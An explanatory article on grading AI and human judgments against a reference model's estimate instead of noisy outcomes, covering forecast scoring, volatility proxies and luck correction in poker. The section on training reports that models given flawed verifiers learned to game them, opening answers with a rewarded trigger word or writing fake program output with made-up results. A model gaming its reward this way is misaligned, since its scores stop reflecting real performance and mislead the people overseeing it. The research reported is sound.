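# Grading AI judgments against a model's estimate of the truth instead of the noisy outcome

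## Why a single outcome is a poor grade, and what a model's estimate changes

AI systems now make many judgments about events that happen once and depend partly on chance, such as whether a patient will survive the month or which candidate will win an election. One way to grade these judgments is to wait and compare each one with what happened. Another is to compare it with a second model's estimate of what was to be expected. Researchers use this second method in football analysis, weather forecasting, intensive care and the training of language models. It makes grades depend much less on luck, but it also introduces the second model's errors. Fairly simple algebra shows when the reduction in luck outweighs those errors.

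When forecasts are graded on a single yes-or-no event, the best grade goes to whoever gave the highest probability to what happened. Before the 2020 US presidential election, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden an 89 percent chance of winning, and he won. A common grade for such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. FiveThirtyEight scored (0.89 − 1)², or about 0.012. A rival who had said 99 percent would have scored 0.0001, and one who had said 60 percent would have scored 0.16. If Biden had lost, the order of the three would have reversed. The scores don't depend on whether 89 percent was a sensible estimate before the election.

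*Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates how many elections it takes to tell forecasters apart by their records. Even under the generous assumptions that each forecaster has a fixed accuracy and elections are independent, a forecaster who picks the right winner 75 percent of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95 percent chance of a better record than a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5 percent chance of being ahead, a 12.5 percent chance of being behind and a 50 percent chance of being level. Telling an 89 percent forecast from an 85 percent one takes 2,588 years if the true probability is always 89 percent.

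### Terms

A judgment is the output being graded, such as a probability, a forecast, a treatment choice, a move in a game or an answer. The realized outcome is what happened in that one case. Outcome noise is the part of the realized outcome that no judge could have foreseen from the information available. A reference model is the model, market or statistical procedure that supplies the estimate used in grading, and the reference estimate is its estimate of the expected outcome in a given case. In reinforcement learning, the grade becomes a reward, the number that training pushes the system to increase. The policy is the system being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs or actions.

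The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, as the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, call a rule proper if a forecast of p gets the best expected score for an event with true probability p, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. A forecaster who wants a good expected Brier score should therefore report an honest belief. Strictly proper rules can still rank imperfect forecasters differently. When Merkle and Steyvers ranked ten people on 21 questions about world events, the Brier ranking and the ranking by the logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, had a correlation of only 0.15. The algebra below is for the Brier score.

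### Two judges and one question

Suppose the true probability of an event is p, in the sense of the best probability anyone could have given from the information available. Judge A states a, judge B states b, and X is the realized outcome, 0 or 1. The difference between their Brier scores is

(a − X)² − (b − X)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2X).

A negative difference means that A did better. Since X is p on average, the difference has mean (a − b)(a + b − 2p), which equals (a − p)² − (b − p)². An evaluator wants this comparison because it measures how much closer to the truth A was than B. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) builds a general method on this fact. The true difference is linear in p, so the average difference in outcome-based scores over many questions correctly estimates the average true difference, even though nobody learns the true probability for any single question.

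Grading against the outcome X adds variance, meaning the average squared distance from the mean. X has variance p(1 − p), so the score difference has variance 4(a − b)²p(1 − p) on each question. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, derives the same expression and notes that 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1. So if two forecasters typically differ by δ, the luck in their average score difference over N questions has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of at most δ/√N. MacKay won his mathematics department's prediction tournament for the 2010 football World Cup, with an average score over the 64 matches that was 0.002 better than that of a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds. By his own rule of thumb, a convincing win needs a margin of about 0.02, so he concludes that he probably got lucky.

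Now put a reference estimate m where X was. The score difference becomes (a − b)(a + b − 2m). There is no X in it, so the outcome noise has gone completely. But compared with the right answer, the mean is now off by

−2(m − p)(a − b).

The error in the comparison between two judges is twice the reference model's error multiplied by the difference between the judges' estimates. A reference estimate that is too high unfairly favors the judge who gave the higher number, and one that is too low favors the judge who gave the lower number. When the judges agree, the reference model's error doesn't affect the comparison.

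### An example with numbers

Suppose p is 0.30, A correctly says 0.30, and B says 0.38. The true difference between their scores is 0.08², or 0.0064, in A's favor. On a single question, the outcome noise in that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.073, more than eleven times the difference itself. The evaluator needs about 525 such questions for the difference to reach two standard errors (twice the typical error of an average, a common threshold for taking a result seriously). That would take ten years at one question a week. If B had said 0.34, the evaluator would need 2,100 questions, because halving the disagreement quadruples the number needed.

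Numbers like these are typical for good forecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, estimates that it takes 2,200 to 15,500 predictions to distinguish such agents from the market consensus. That range assumes the small differences seen in its simulations and an 80 percent chance of detecting them.

Using a reference model removes the need to wait for outcomes. Suppose its estimate is 0.35, which is only five points from the truth and closer to it than B's 0.38. Against that estimate, A scores 0.0025 and B scores 0.0009, so B wrongly ranks first. The same happens on every further question of this kind, with no scatter in the results to suggest an error. Any reference estimate above 0.34, the midpoint between the two judges, puts B first. The same reference model can also err in A's favor. If B had said 0.22 instead, an equally large mistake in the other direction,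 the reference estimate of 0.35 would put A ahead by 0.0144, more than double the real margin.

So how many questions does it take before outcomes are the better basis? With N outcomes, the comparison has an expected squared error of 4(a − b)²p(1 − p)/N. With a reference model whose error is constant, the squared error stays at 4(a − b)²(m − p)² however many questions there are. The disagreement cancels, and the two are equal when

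N = p(1 − p) / (m − p)².

In the example this is 0.21/0.0025, or 84 questions. With fewer questions, the reference estimate measures the margin between A and B more accurately, and with more, the outcomes do. A constant error of 0.10 would lower the crossover to 21 questions, and an error of 0.01 would raise it to 2,100. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, found the same pattern when they simulated a related problem, estimating an event's hidden probability from an average of either market prices or outcomes. Prices did better when there were few similar events, and outcomes did better when there were many. As the market's bias grew, the crossover came at a smaller number of events.

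The crossover formula is about the size of the margin, but an evaluator may only care who is ahead. At 84 questions, both methods have a typical error of 0.008, which is larger than the true margin. Grading by outcomes would put A first a bit less than four times in five, while grading against the reference estimate of 0.35 would never do so. Between 84 and 525 questions, outcomes give the more accurate estimate of the margin but still can't reliably show who is ahead.

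### Which errors average out

In a real test, the reference model's error and the judges' disagreement vary from question to question, so the error's effect on the comparison between judges depends on the average of (m − p)(a − b) over all questions.

Suppose the reference model's errors are typically 0.05, as before, but vary randomly from question to question, independently of A's and B's answers. The variance these errors add is 1/84 of the outcome noise, so six or seven questions now compare A and B as reliably as 525 did with outcomes. Of two reference models with the same typical error, one can therefore rank A and B correctly after a few questions while the other ranks them wrongly however many questions are used. Even a constant error can be harmless. If A's estimates are above B's as often as below, and by similar amounts, the products cancel, and a reference model that always runs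 five points high still gives the right ranking.

Errors that are independent from case to case average out. A shared error, one that recurs across cases, does not, unless the judges' disagreements happen to balance. Grimmer and colleagues have a formula that makes the difference visible, although they wrote it for a slightly different purpose: using the results in individual states to get more data out of each election. If a forecaster's errors in N states have variance σ² and correlation ρ within an election, then after T elections the measured accuracy has variance

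σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T.

Adding states shrinks the left-hand term but doesn't change σ²ρ/T, because a polling failure that affects every state at once is one observation. Likewise, adding questions to a test that uses a single reference model doesn't reduce the error those questions share through the model.

Averaging several reference models reduces this problem only as far as their errors differ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families grade the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the effective number of independent votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) for k voters, gives 2.18 for the nine models, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6.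 All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a higher figure of about 3.5 independent votes from ten open-weight models. These models were grading text, and a panel of forecasting models could be more or less diverse, but the same formula would apply.

The worst case is a reference model that makes the same mistakes as one of the judges. Then (m − p) and (a − b) tend to have the same sign, and their product does not cancel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes. Across 71 language models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing, and more accurate models made more similar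 errors. The team then used one model's answers in place of the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, while it understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever that model was wrong.

Grading against human estimates does not necessarily avoid shared bias. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the average bias of three language models' forecasts with the bias of human forecasts, category by category. The correlation was 0.87 for human forecasts made before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 for those made after. A human crowd estimate from the earlier period would probably have made the models look more accurate than they were. Because the correlation can change, an evaluator would have to measure it for each test.

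### How the trade worked out in a forecasting tournament

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, put the condition for a fair reference estimate into a theorem. Scoring by squared difference from an estimate is strictly proper if and only if the estimate is, on average, equal to the true probability. The broader requirement for comparing judges is that a reference estimate be conditionally unbiased, that is, right on average given everything the judges knew when they judged. (Econometricians have worked out more general conditions for a correct ranking in their work on financial volatility.)

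Witkowski and colleagues then tried the idea on data from the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. Their reference estimate was the participants' average forecast, moved towards 0 or 1 because crowd averages tend to be too cautious. They took 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common and asked how often a small set of questions would identify the better forecaster of a pair. The reference estimate did slightly better than the outcomes for sets of up to four questions, and worse for larger sets. With 30 questions, the estimated probability of identifying the better forecaster was 0.73 using the reference estimate and 0.82 using outcomes. The researchers suspect that bias remaining in the crowd average explains the weaker result. The crossover came much earlier than the 84 questions of the worked example, which may be because they counted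 correct rankings rather than measuring margins.

The reference estimate did fairly well, given that it was available in the first week of a question, months before some of the outcomes. A bias of known size can also be corrected. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a second approach, surrogate scoring, which scores forecasts against a noisy signal with estimated error rates and then removes the resulting bias from the score. But the size of the bias is hard to measure. For events with a true probability of 0.30, it takes about 336 outcomes to detect, at two standard errors, that a reference model runs five points high. An evaluator with that many outcomes has less need of a reference model for that test, although the corrected model would still be useful for the next one.

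### Three ways to use an estimate

Everything so far concerns replacement, which scores against the reference estimate and ignores the realized outcome. Correction keeps the realized outcome and subtracts a term built from the reference estimate. This term, which statisticians call a control variate, has an expected value of zero, so a bad reference model removes less noise but introduces no bias. A blend scores against a weighted mix of the reference estimate and the realized outcome, so it keeps some of the outcome noise and takes on some of the reference model's error.

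People often confuse these three because they all start from the same estimate and can produce steadier numbers than raw outcomes. They differ in what happens when the estimate is wrong.

### Why training raises the stakes

In a test, a biased reference model produces a wrong ranking. The error can be serious, but it doesn't change the systems being ranked, and an evaluator who discovers the bias can recompute the ranking. In training, the score is the reward, and the policy changes to increase it. A reward of −(a − m)² is highest when a = m, so a policy trained for long enough against a reference model that runs five percentage points too high will learn to answer 0.35 where the truth is 0.30. Training on outcomes would have pulled it towards 0.30, though slowly and very noisily.

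In a test, the reference model's errors may be unrelated to how the two judges differ, and then they average out. Training also removes this protection. The two judges are now in effect the policy before and after an update, and the update moves towards higher reward. If the policy can predict the reference model's error from its input, the update will tend to move towards that error, and the product (m − p)(a − b) will no longer average out to zero. Errors the policy cannot predict still behave like ordinary noise.

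Egashira, Vero and colleagues demonstrated the difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), using a task with no outcome noise. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and deliberately put errors into the verifier, the program that checks each answer and assigns the reward. When the verifier made mistakes at random, the models learned more slowly but reached a similar level. When it wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format, and again were only delayed. Accuracy suffered more when the verifier wrongly accepted any answer that contained a particular word. With "Certainly" as the word, the models learned to begin their answers with it and their arithmetic stopped improving. With "python", they learned to write something resembling a computer program, followed by a made-up result, and accuracy ended at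 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent after training with a correct verifier. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these results, because a trigger word that is rare at first becomes common once it is rewarded.

*Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), similarly concludes that the structure of a reward's errors matters more than their rate. In one of those studies, a model scored 72 percent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 76 percent after training with correct rewards. Random errors are not always so harmless, and another model in the same study collapsed at an error rate of 30 percent. Most of this evidence comes from right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics and programming, where errors are easy to count. A reference model that estimates probabilities will have less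 obvious errors.

The reference model's errors can also change as the policy improves, a problem related to what reward-model researchers call overoptimization. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a stronger one. An audit of the reference model before training covers only the outputs the policy produces at that point, and the policy produces different ones as it trains.

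## Volatility forecasts and the conditions for a correct ranking

Banks and investment funds forecast how much the price of a share or a currency will move from one day to the next. They usually measure this by the variance of the day's return (the percentage change in price) or by its square root, the volatility. Nobody observes the variance, even afterwards. Suppose a forecaster predicts a variance of 1 for tomorrow's return, in squared percentage points, so a typical move is about one percent. The next day gives only one return, say −0.3 percent, which would be unremarkable whether the variance was 0.1, 1 or 4.

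The simplest benchmark for a volatility forecast is the day's squared return. Daily returns average about zero, so the squared return equals the variance on average, but it is very noisy. If returns are normally distributed, it is below a tenth of the true variance on a quarter of days and above three times the true variance on one day in twelve. A better estimate is the realized variance, which is the sum of the squared returns over each five-minute interval in the day. It has the same average as the squared daily return but is much less noisy. In a simple model with no price jumps and constant volatility within the day, using m intraday returns divides the variance of the noise by m. The New York Stock Exchange is open for 78 five-minute intervals a day, so in this model five-minute returns would divide it by 78.

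Grading against realized variance is a form of replacement, although here the reference estimate is measured from the same day's prices rather than predicted. Econometricians call both realized variance and the squared return proxies for the true variance.

### Scores that keep the ranking

Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, worked out which scores rank two variance forecasts in the same order against a proxy as against the true variance. The proxy has to be conditionally unbiased, so that its average, given everything known before the day began, is the true variance. The score, for which lower is better, has to take the form

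L(v, h) = A(h) + B(v) + C(h)(v − h),

where h is the forecast, v is the proxy, C is a strictly decreasing function and A is an antiderivative of C. Under some technical conditions, every score of this form works with every conditionally unbiased proxy, and no other score does.

The term B(v) is the same for both forecasters, so it cancels when an evaluator compares them. The remaining difference in scores is linear in v, as with the Brier score, so the average difference depends on v only through its average.

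Squared error, (v − h)², belongs to this family. So does QLIKE, which takes its name from the statistical method of quasi-likelihood:

QLIKE(v, h) = log h + v/h.

Patton proved that, apart from constants and terms that cancel, squared error is the only member of the family that depends only on the difference between v and h, and QLIKE is the only one that depends only on their ratio.

These scores always rank the true variance first, but they can disagree about two imperfect forecasts. If the true variance is 1, a forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 and a forecast of 2 has a squared error of 1, so squared error ranks 0.5 higher. QLIKE ranks 2 higher, because its losses are 1.31 for 0.5 and 1.19 for 2. A better proxy can't resolve the disagreement, because the example already uses the true variance. Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*,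 make this objection to relying on robustness alone and show that two robust scores can produce completely contradictory rankings.

Patton's own test on 2,500 days of IBM share prices gave a similar result. Under QLIKE, the RiskMetrics forecast, which gives recent days more weight, scored better than a plain 60-day average. Under squared error, the 60-day average scored better, but the difference was not statistically significant. An evaluator still has to decide how much worse it is to underestimate risk than to overestimate it.

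### How absolute error rewards the wrong forecast

A few extreme days dominate squared error, so many researchers switched to less sensitive scores, such as the absolute error |v − h|. When v is the squared return, absolute error produces a wrong ranking because the forecast that minimizes its expected value is the median of v, whereas the variance is the mean of v. For a normal return with variance σ², half of all days have a return within 0.674σ of zero, so the median squared return is 0.674²σ², or about 0.45σ².

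When the true variance σ² is 1, a forecaster who reports it has an expected absolute error of 0.968 against the squared return, while one who reports 0.45 has an expected error of 0.857 and ranks higher. Even a forecast of zero variance has an expected error of 1.000, only slightly worse than the true forecast. More days of data only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The squared return is an unbiased estimate of the variance here, so the wrong ranking is due entirely to using absolute error as the score.

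Other popular scores reward forecasts that are too low or too high. Squared error between standard deviations is lowest, on average, for a forecast of 0.64 times the true variance, because the average absolute return is less than the standard deviation. Squared proportional error, (v/h − 1)², is lowest on average for a forecast of three times the true variance. Patton argues that such distortions explain why studies using several scores often reported conflicting rankings. The distortions shrink as the proxy improves. With a proxy built from 78 five-minute returns, average absolute error in the simple model is lowest for a forecast of 0.99 times the true variance.

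Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, extended the result beyond volatility. They call a score ordering robust if replacing the true value with a conditionally unbiased proxy never changes which forecaster is ahead in expectation, and exactly robust if the expected margin also stays the same. They proved that the two conditions are equivalent, so a score that always preserves the order also preserves the margin. The scores that meet these conditions are the Bregman losses, a family that includes squared error and QLIKE. They also proved that only forecasts of a mean can be ranked robustly with such a proxy. A ranking of median forecasts can change when the target contains measurement error.

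One of their simulations shows that absolute error causes problems even when the mean and median coincide. It used a symmetric distribution and two forecasts with equal expected absolute error against the true target. Adding noise with half the target's variance changed the expected difference between the forecasts' absolute errors from zero to 0.005. Although this difference is tiny, a standard test of equal accuracy rejected equality too often, and did so more often as the sample grew from 5,000 to 20,000 observations.

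### Why a less noisy estimate needs fewer days

Even with a robust score, the choice of proxy affects how soon a comparison becomes informative. As with the Brier score, the variance of the noise in a squared-error comparison is 4(h₁ − h₂)² times the variance of the proxy. Suppose one forecaster reports the true variance every day and another reports a value 20 percent too high. In the simple model, the expected difference reaches two standard errors after the following number of days:

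| Proxy | Variance of the proxy, in units of σ⁴ | Days needed | Forecast favored by absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared daily return | 2.00 | 800 | 0.45σ² |
| 13 half-hour returns | 0.15 | 62 | 0.95σ² |
| 78 five-minute returns | 0.03 | 11 | 0.99σ² |

A year has about 250 trading days, so using five-minute prices shortens the wait from more than three years to about two weeks. Traders without such detailed data can use the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices. When suitably rescaled, this gap has about a fifth of the squared return's noise variance.

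Holzmann and Klar (2023), in *Using proxies to improve forecast evaluation*, showed more generally that a less noisy proxy lowers the variance of the score difference, which raises the comparison test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. Their results also cover forecasts of other moments, such as the average cube of a return, and ratios of moments. They illustrated the results with simulated intraday prices and with returns on several cryptocurrencies.

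The gains on real data can be smaller than in the table. In Patton's IBM comparison, RiskMetrics' advantage under QLIKE was significant at the 5 percent level with realized variance, whether from 65-minute, 15-minute or 5-minute returns, but only at the 10 percent level with squared daily returns.

Hoga and Dimitriadis show that a better proxy can reduce only part of the variance of the average score difference. One part comes from real changes in the margin over time, and the other comes from the proxy's noise, which disappears only if the proxy equals the true conditional mean. In economic statistics, the available figures are the outcome plus measurement error, so a proxy can at best approach the outcome, which contains noise of its own. The paper compares forecasts of US economic growth made one, two and four quarters ahead. Forecasts made closer to the quarter in question should win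 because they use more information. In all 12 comparisons, the evidence for this was stronger with the most recently revised growth figures than with the first published ones.

Wang, An and Zhu (2021) point out in *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* that Patton's guarantee concerns long-run averages. Over a few days, a noisy proxy can easily reverse the ranking. Suppose the rival's forecast is 20 percent too low instead of too high. If the proxy is the squared daily return and forecasts are scored by squared error, the rival beats the true variance on about 66 percent of days, because most squared returns are small. The true variance has the lower average error only because it does much better on the few days with large returns. If the proxy is built from 78 five-minute returns instead, the rival wins on about 28 percent of days.

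Large price jumps make this worse. Wang and colleagues were particularly interested in Bitcoin, which lost more than 20 percent in a single day in March 2020. They construct proxies that limit the influence of extreme returns, which reduces noise but introduces some bias. They relax the limit as the number of days grows, so the bias fades when there is enough data to do without the limit. On Bitcoin returns, their proxy and an ordinary weighted average led to similar conclusions over long samples, but their proxy gave more stable comparisons over short ones.

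### The same condition for probabilities

Patton's proof assumed that the proxy has a continuous distribution, which rules out yes-or-no outcomes. Hoga and Dimitriadis removed that restriction. The proper proxy scoring rules of Witkowski and colleagues apply directly to probabilities. In their model, an event has a true probability θ, and the evaluator sees a proxy drawn from a distribution that depends on θ. The forecaster knows θ and the distribution but not the value drawn. The proxy can come from any source, such as a crowd average or a market price.

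Their general theorem starts from the report that a score rewards. Squared error rewards reporting the mean of whatever the evaluator grades against, and absolute error rewards reporting the median. Scoring against a proxy is strictly proper if the rewarded quantity equals θ for every possible θ. For squared error, this is the unbiasedness condition. A crowd whose forecasts are too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones would fail it, even if those errors cancelled over a whole tournament.

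The realized outcome is also a proxy for the event's probability θ, since it is 0 or 1 with mean θ. Its median is 0 whenever θ is below one half, so absolute error can rank forecasts incorrectly here too. For an event with probability 0.30, a forecast of 0.30 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 0 has one of only 0.30.

In the Good Judgment test, Witkowski and colleagues adjusted the average forecast y to

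y² / (y² + (1 − y)²),

which moves a crowd average of 0.70 to 0.84. Their justification uses a coin that lands heads either 80 or 20 percent of the time, with both kinds equally likely. Two people each flip it once in private and see heads, so each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 0.68. Together they have seen two heads, and the right forecast is about 0.76. But if they had both watched the same flip, 0.68 would already be right and any adjustment would add an error. The exponent of 2 came from earlier seasons of the tournament. It worked well across many questions, but it can't have been right for each one, because forecasters share more information on some questions than on others.

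This may be part of why the proxy did worse than outcomes at identifying the better forecaster from 30 questions. It did better when Witkowski and colleagues used proxy scores on 30 questions to predict which of two forecasters would have the better score on those same questions once the outcomes were known. The proxy picked the winner 71 percent of the time, as often as outcome-based scores from 30 other questions did. A forecasting platform could therefore use such a proxy to give better forecasters more weight while the questions are still open.

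### Checking that the estimate is unbiased

All these results assume that the proxy is conditionally unbiased, but *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic* (Nagata and Oya, 2012) argues that realized variance probably isn't. One reason is that buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive, so recorded prices bounce between two levels even when the value of a share hasn't changed. Each bounce adds to the sum of squared returns. If every recorded price contains an independent error with variance ω², realized variance computed from m intraday returns overstates the day's variance by 2mω² on average.

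More frequent prices reduce the noise in realized variance but increase its bias. For a share with a daily volatility of 1 percent and typical price errors of 0.02 percent, realized variance is about 6 percent too high with five-minute returns and 31 percent too high with one-minute returns. In the earlier example, one forecaster reports the true variance of 1 and a rival reports 1.2. With five-minute returns, the true forecast still scores better, but its expected margin under squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.015. With one-minute returns, the rival leads by 0.085.

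In the simple model, the squared gap between the logarithms of the day's highest and lowest prices is about 2.8 times the variance, so an evaluator who uses it as a proxy has to divide by that factor. The right factor depends on how prices actually move, and a wrong one biases the proxy.

An evaluator can look for bias by comparing realized variance with squared daily returns, which price errors barely affect. But squared returns are so noisy that detecting a 6 percent bias at two standard errors would take about 2,000 trading days, or eight years. The comparison would also measure only the average bias, and the gap between buying and selling prices tends to widen in turbulent markets, which may be when the forecasters disagree most. No test can establish the bias on a particular day, because that day's true variance is unknown.

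Hoga and Dimitriadis faced the same difficulty with economic growth, whose true value nobody knows. They checked whether six published estimates differed from one another in predictable ways. Only 2 of 75 tests rejected unbiasedness at the 5 percent level, fewer than expected by chance. They acknowledge that this check can't detect a bias common to all six. They think such a bias is unlikely because the estimates use different methods, but five of the six use spending data.

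## Subtracting luck from poker results

Grading volatility forecasts against realized variance gives the right ranking only if realized variance is unbiased, which is hard to check. Poker researchers avoid this problem by subtracting from the result of each hand an estimate of how lucky the player was. To do this, they have to know the odds of each chance event and settle on their estimates before they see the cards.

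### Why a week of poker can be inconclusive

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and bet in several rounds while five shared cards appear on the table. Either player can bet any number of chips, up to all they have, or fold and give up the pot. Each hand starts with two forced bets. The larger one is called the big blind, and it is the unit for results.

In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals consider that a huge margin, but it was only on the edge of statistical significance, as Burch, Schmid and colleagues note in *AIVAT* (2017). In their simulations of the game, the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. If the Claudico match was similar, its average result had a standard error of 4.6 big blinds per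 100 hands, so the loss was about two standard errors from zero. Showing a margin of 5 big blinds per 100 hands with the same confidence would take about 270,000 hands, or more than three weeks at the match's pace.

### The control variate

Statisticians have a standard way to remove noise that they can partly explain. Let v be the result of a hand, and let w be another quantity that tends to rise and fall with v, such as the quality of a player's cards. The evaluator has to know ω, the average value of w. The corrected result is

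v̂ = v − c(w − ω),

where c is a constant. Since w − ω is zero on average, v̂ has the same average as v, whatever the value of c. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give its variance as

Var(v̂) = Var(v) + c² Var(w) − 2c Cov(v, w),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. The variance is smallest when c = Cov(v, w)/Var(w), and it is then

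(1 − ρ²) Var(v),

where ρ is the correlation between v and w. A correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance. Removing nine tenths, which would cut the number of hands needed by a factor of ten, takes a correlation of about 0.95.

### Why a wrong estimate does no harm on average

Suppose a fair coin pays +10 on heads and −10 on tails, so the true average is 0. A reference model wrongly values heads at +8 and tails at −4. Replacing the payoffs with these values would give an average of +2, and more flips would not correct the error.

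To correct for luck, the evaluator calculates how much the flip changed the value from its average beforehand, then subtracts that change from the result. After heads, the change is 8 − 2 = 6, so the corrected result is 10 − 6 = +4. After tails, it is −4 − 2 = −6, so the corrected result is −10 + 6 = −4. The corrected results average 0, as they should, and the variance falls from 100 to 16. This example uses a coefficient of one, but the best coefficient is 5/3, which would make the corrected result exactly 0 on every flip.

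The average stays right for any values the model might give. If outcome o has probability p(o) and value u(o), the average amount subtracted is

Σ p(o)u(o) − Σ p(o)u(o) = 0.

Even a model that swaps the two values, giving −4 for heads and +8 for tails, leaves the average at 0. It turns the results into +16 and −16, so the evaluator would do better without it, but more flips would still lead to the right answer.

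Wrong probabilities, however, bias the corrected results. If the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and the evaluator assumes 50 percent, the corrected results average +0.8 instead of the true +2. Poker suits the method because the odds of drawing each card from a deck are known.

### How AIVAT works

Burch and colleagues' action-informed value assessment tool (AIVAT) applies this idea to a whole hand of poker. Its reference model is a value function that estimates how many chips a player can expect to win from a given situation.

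Whenever the dealer reveals a card, the evaluator averages the values of the situations that each possible card would have produced, then subtracts from the player's result the amount by which the actual card's value exceeded that average. This lowers the score of a player who drew a lucky card and raises the score of an unlucky one. Two earlier techniques already made this correction. DIVAT (2006) needed a strategy for every player in order to compute the values, while MIVAT (2009) allowed any value function.

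Luck also comes from the players' moves, because good poker players randomize their play so that opponents can't predict it. When one player is a program, the evaluator can look up the probability of each of its moves. Suppose a human bluffs with a worthless hand, and the program's strategy is to fold half the time and call half the time. The human wins 10 chips if the program folds and loses 20 if it calls, so the bluff is worth −5 on average. AIVAT subtracts 15 from the human's result if the program folds and adds 15 if it calls, so the human scores −5 either way. AIVAT can't do the same for the human's own moves, because nobody knows how often the human would have bluffed.

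AIVAT also averages over the program's hidden cards, an idea from a 2008 technique called imaginary observations. The human can't see those cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were. So the evaluator can list every hand the program might have held, weight each by how likely the program was to bet as it did with that hand, and average the results. Suppose the program wins 100 chips, but it would have bet the same way with three other equally likely hands, each of which would have lost 100. The averaged result is a loss of 50 chips. AIVAT applies the same averaging to the corrections for cards and moves.

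*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all three parts. Language models each played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman poker program. GPT-5.4 won 29.05 big blinds per 100 hands, several times what a strong professional usually wins. Averaging over the cards the program could have held reduces this to 5.52. Subtracting another 9.59 for lucky cards and 13.77 for moves by the program that happened to favor GPT-5.4 leaves a loss of 17.84, with a standard error of 3.71.

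Claude Opus 4.6 similarly went from a raw win of 20.94 to a corrected loss of 20.35. Only these two of the 19 agents finished ahead in chips. GPT-5.3 had the best corrected score, −16.04, but lost 26.34 in chips.

Even after correction for luck, the score estimates only expected winnings against this opponent, which doesn't adapt. Provost and colleagues point out that the score therefore doesn't penalize predictable play, which they think would make the models easy to exploit.

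### How many hands it saves

Burch and colleagues simulated a million hands of no-limit hold'em between two copies of a weak program. The corrections used only one copy's strategy. The table shows how many hands each method needs to match the precision of 100,000 uncorrected hands.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in big blinds | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 13.0 | 100,000 |
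| Correcting for cards (MIVAT) | 10.6 | 67,000 |
| Also averaging over hidden cards | 8.0 | 38,000 |
| AIVAT | 4.0 | 10,000 |

The reduction was again about tenfold when a much stronger program replaced one of the copies. The value function was crude in both cases, because it came from a small, simplified version of the game in which most card situations were indistinguishable.

Burch and colleagues checked AIVAT for bias in Leduc hold'em, a smaller game where they could calculate the true answer. They set an expert against an opponent that called or raised at random, but used a value function built for expert play on both sides. The expert's true average was 0.694 chips per hand. AIVAT's estimate from 100,000 hands was 0.691, within its standard error of 0.005, and the standard deviation per hand fell from 5.8 to 1.4. When AIVAT also used the random player's strategy, the standard deviation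 rose to 1.8, so extra corrections can add noise when the value function is wrong. When two experts played each other and the value function was nearly perfect, the standard deviation fell by more than 99 percent.

The best-known use of AIVAT is the match in which the program Pluribus played 10,000 hands of six-player poker against five professionals at a time. Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand in chips, or 7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 88 mbb. After correction, it won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. The raw loss could have come from anything between a bad player and an excellent one. The corrected win is 1.9 standard errors above zero, which is significant at the 5 percent level in the one-sided test usual for such matches but would narrowly miss that level in a two-sided test.

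When the players are language models, correcting for luck mainly saves money. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, gave models a library of rules written by expert players and tested them against GTO Wizard AI. They estimate that the correction reduced variance roughly thirtyfold in these tests, so 5,000 hands per model gave about as much precision as 150,000 uncorrected hands. Playing that many would have cost between $10,500 and $45,000 per model and setup. With the rules, GPT-5.5's loss fell from 132 to 57 mbb per hand. The standard error of this difference is about 33. Without the correction it would have been about 180, far too large to detect the 75 mbb improvement.

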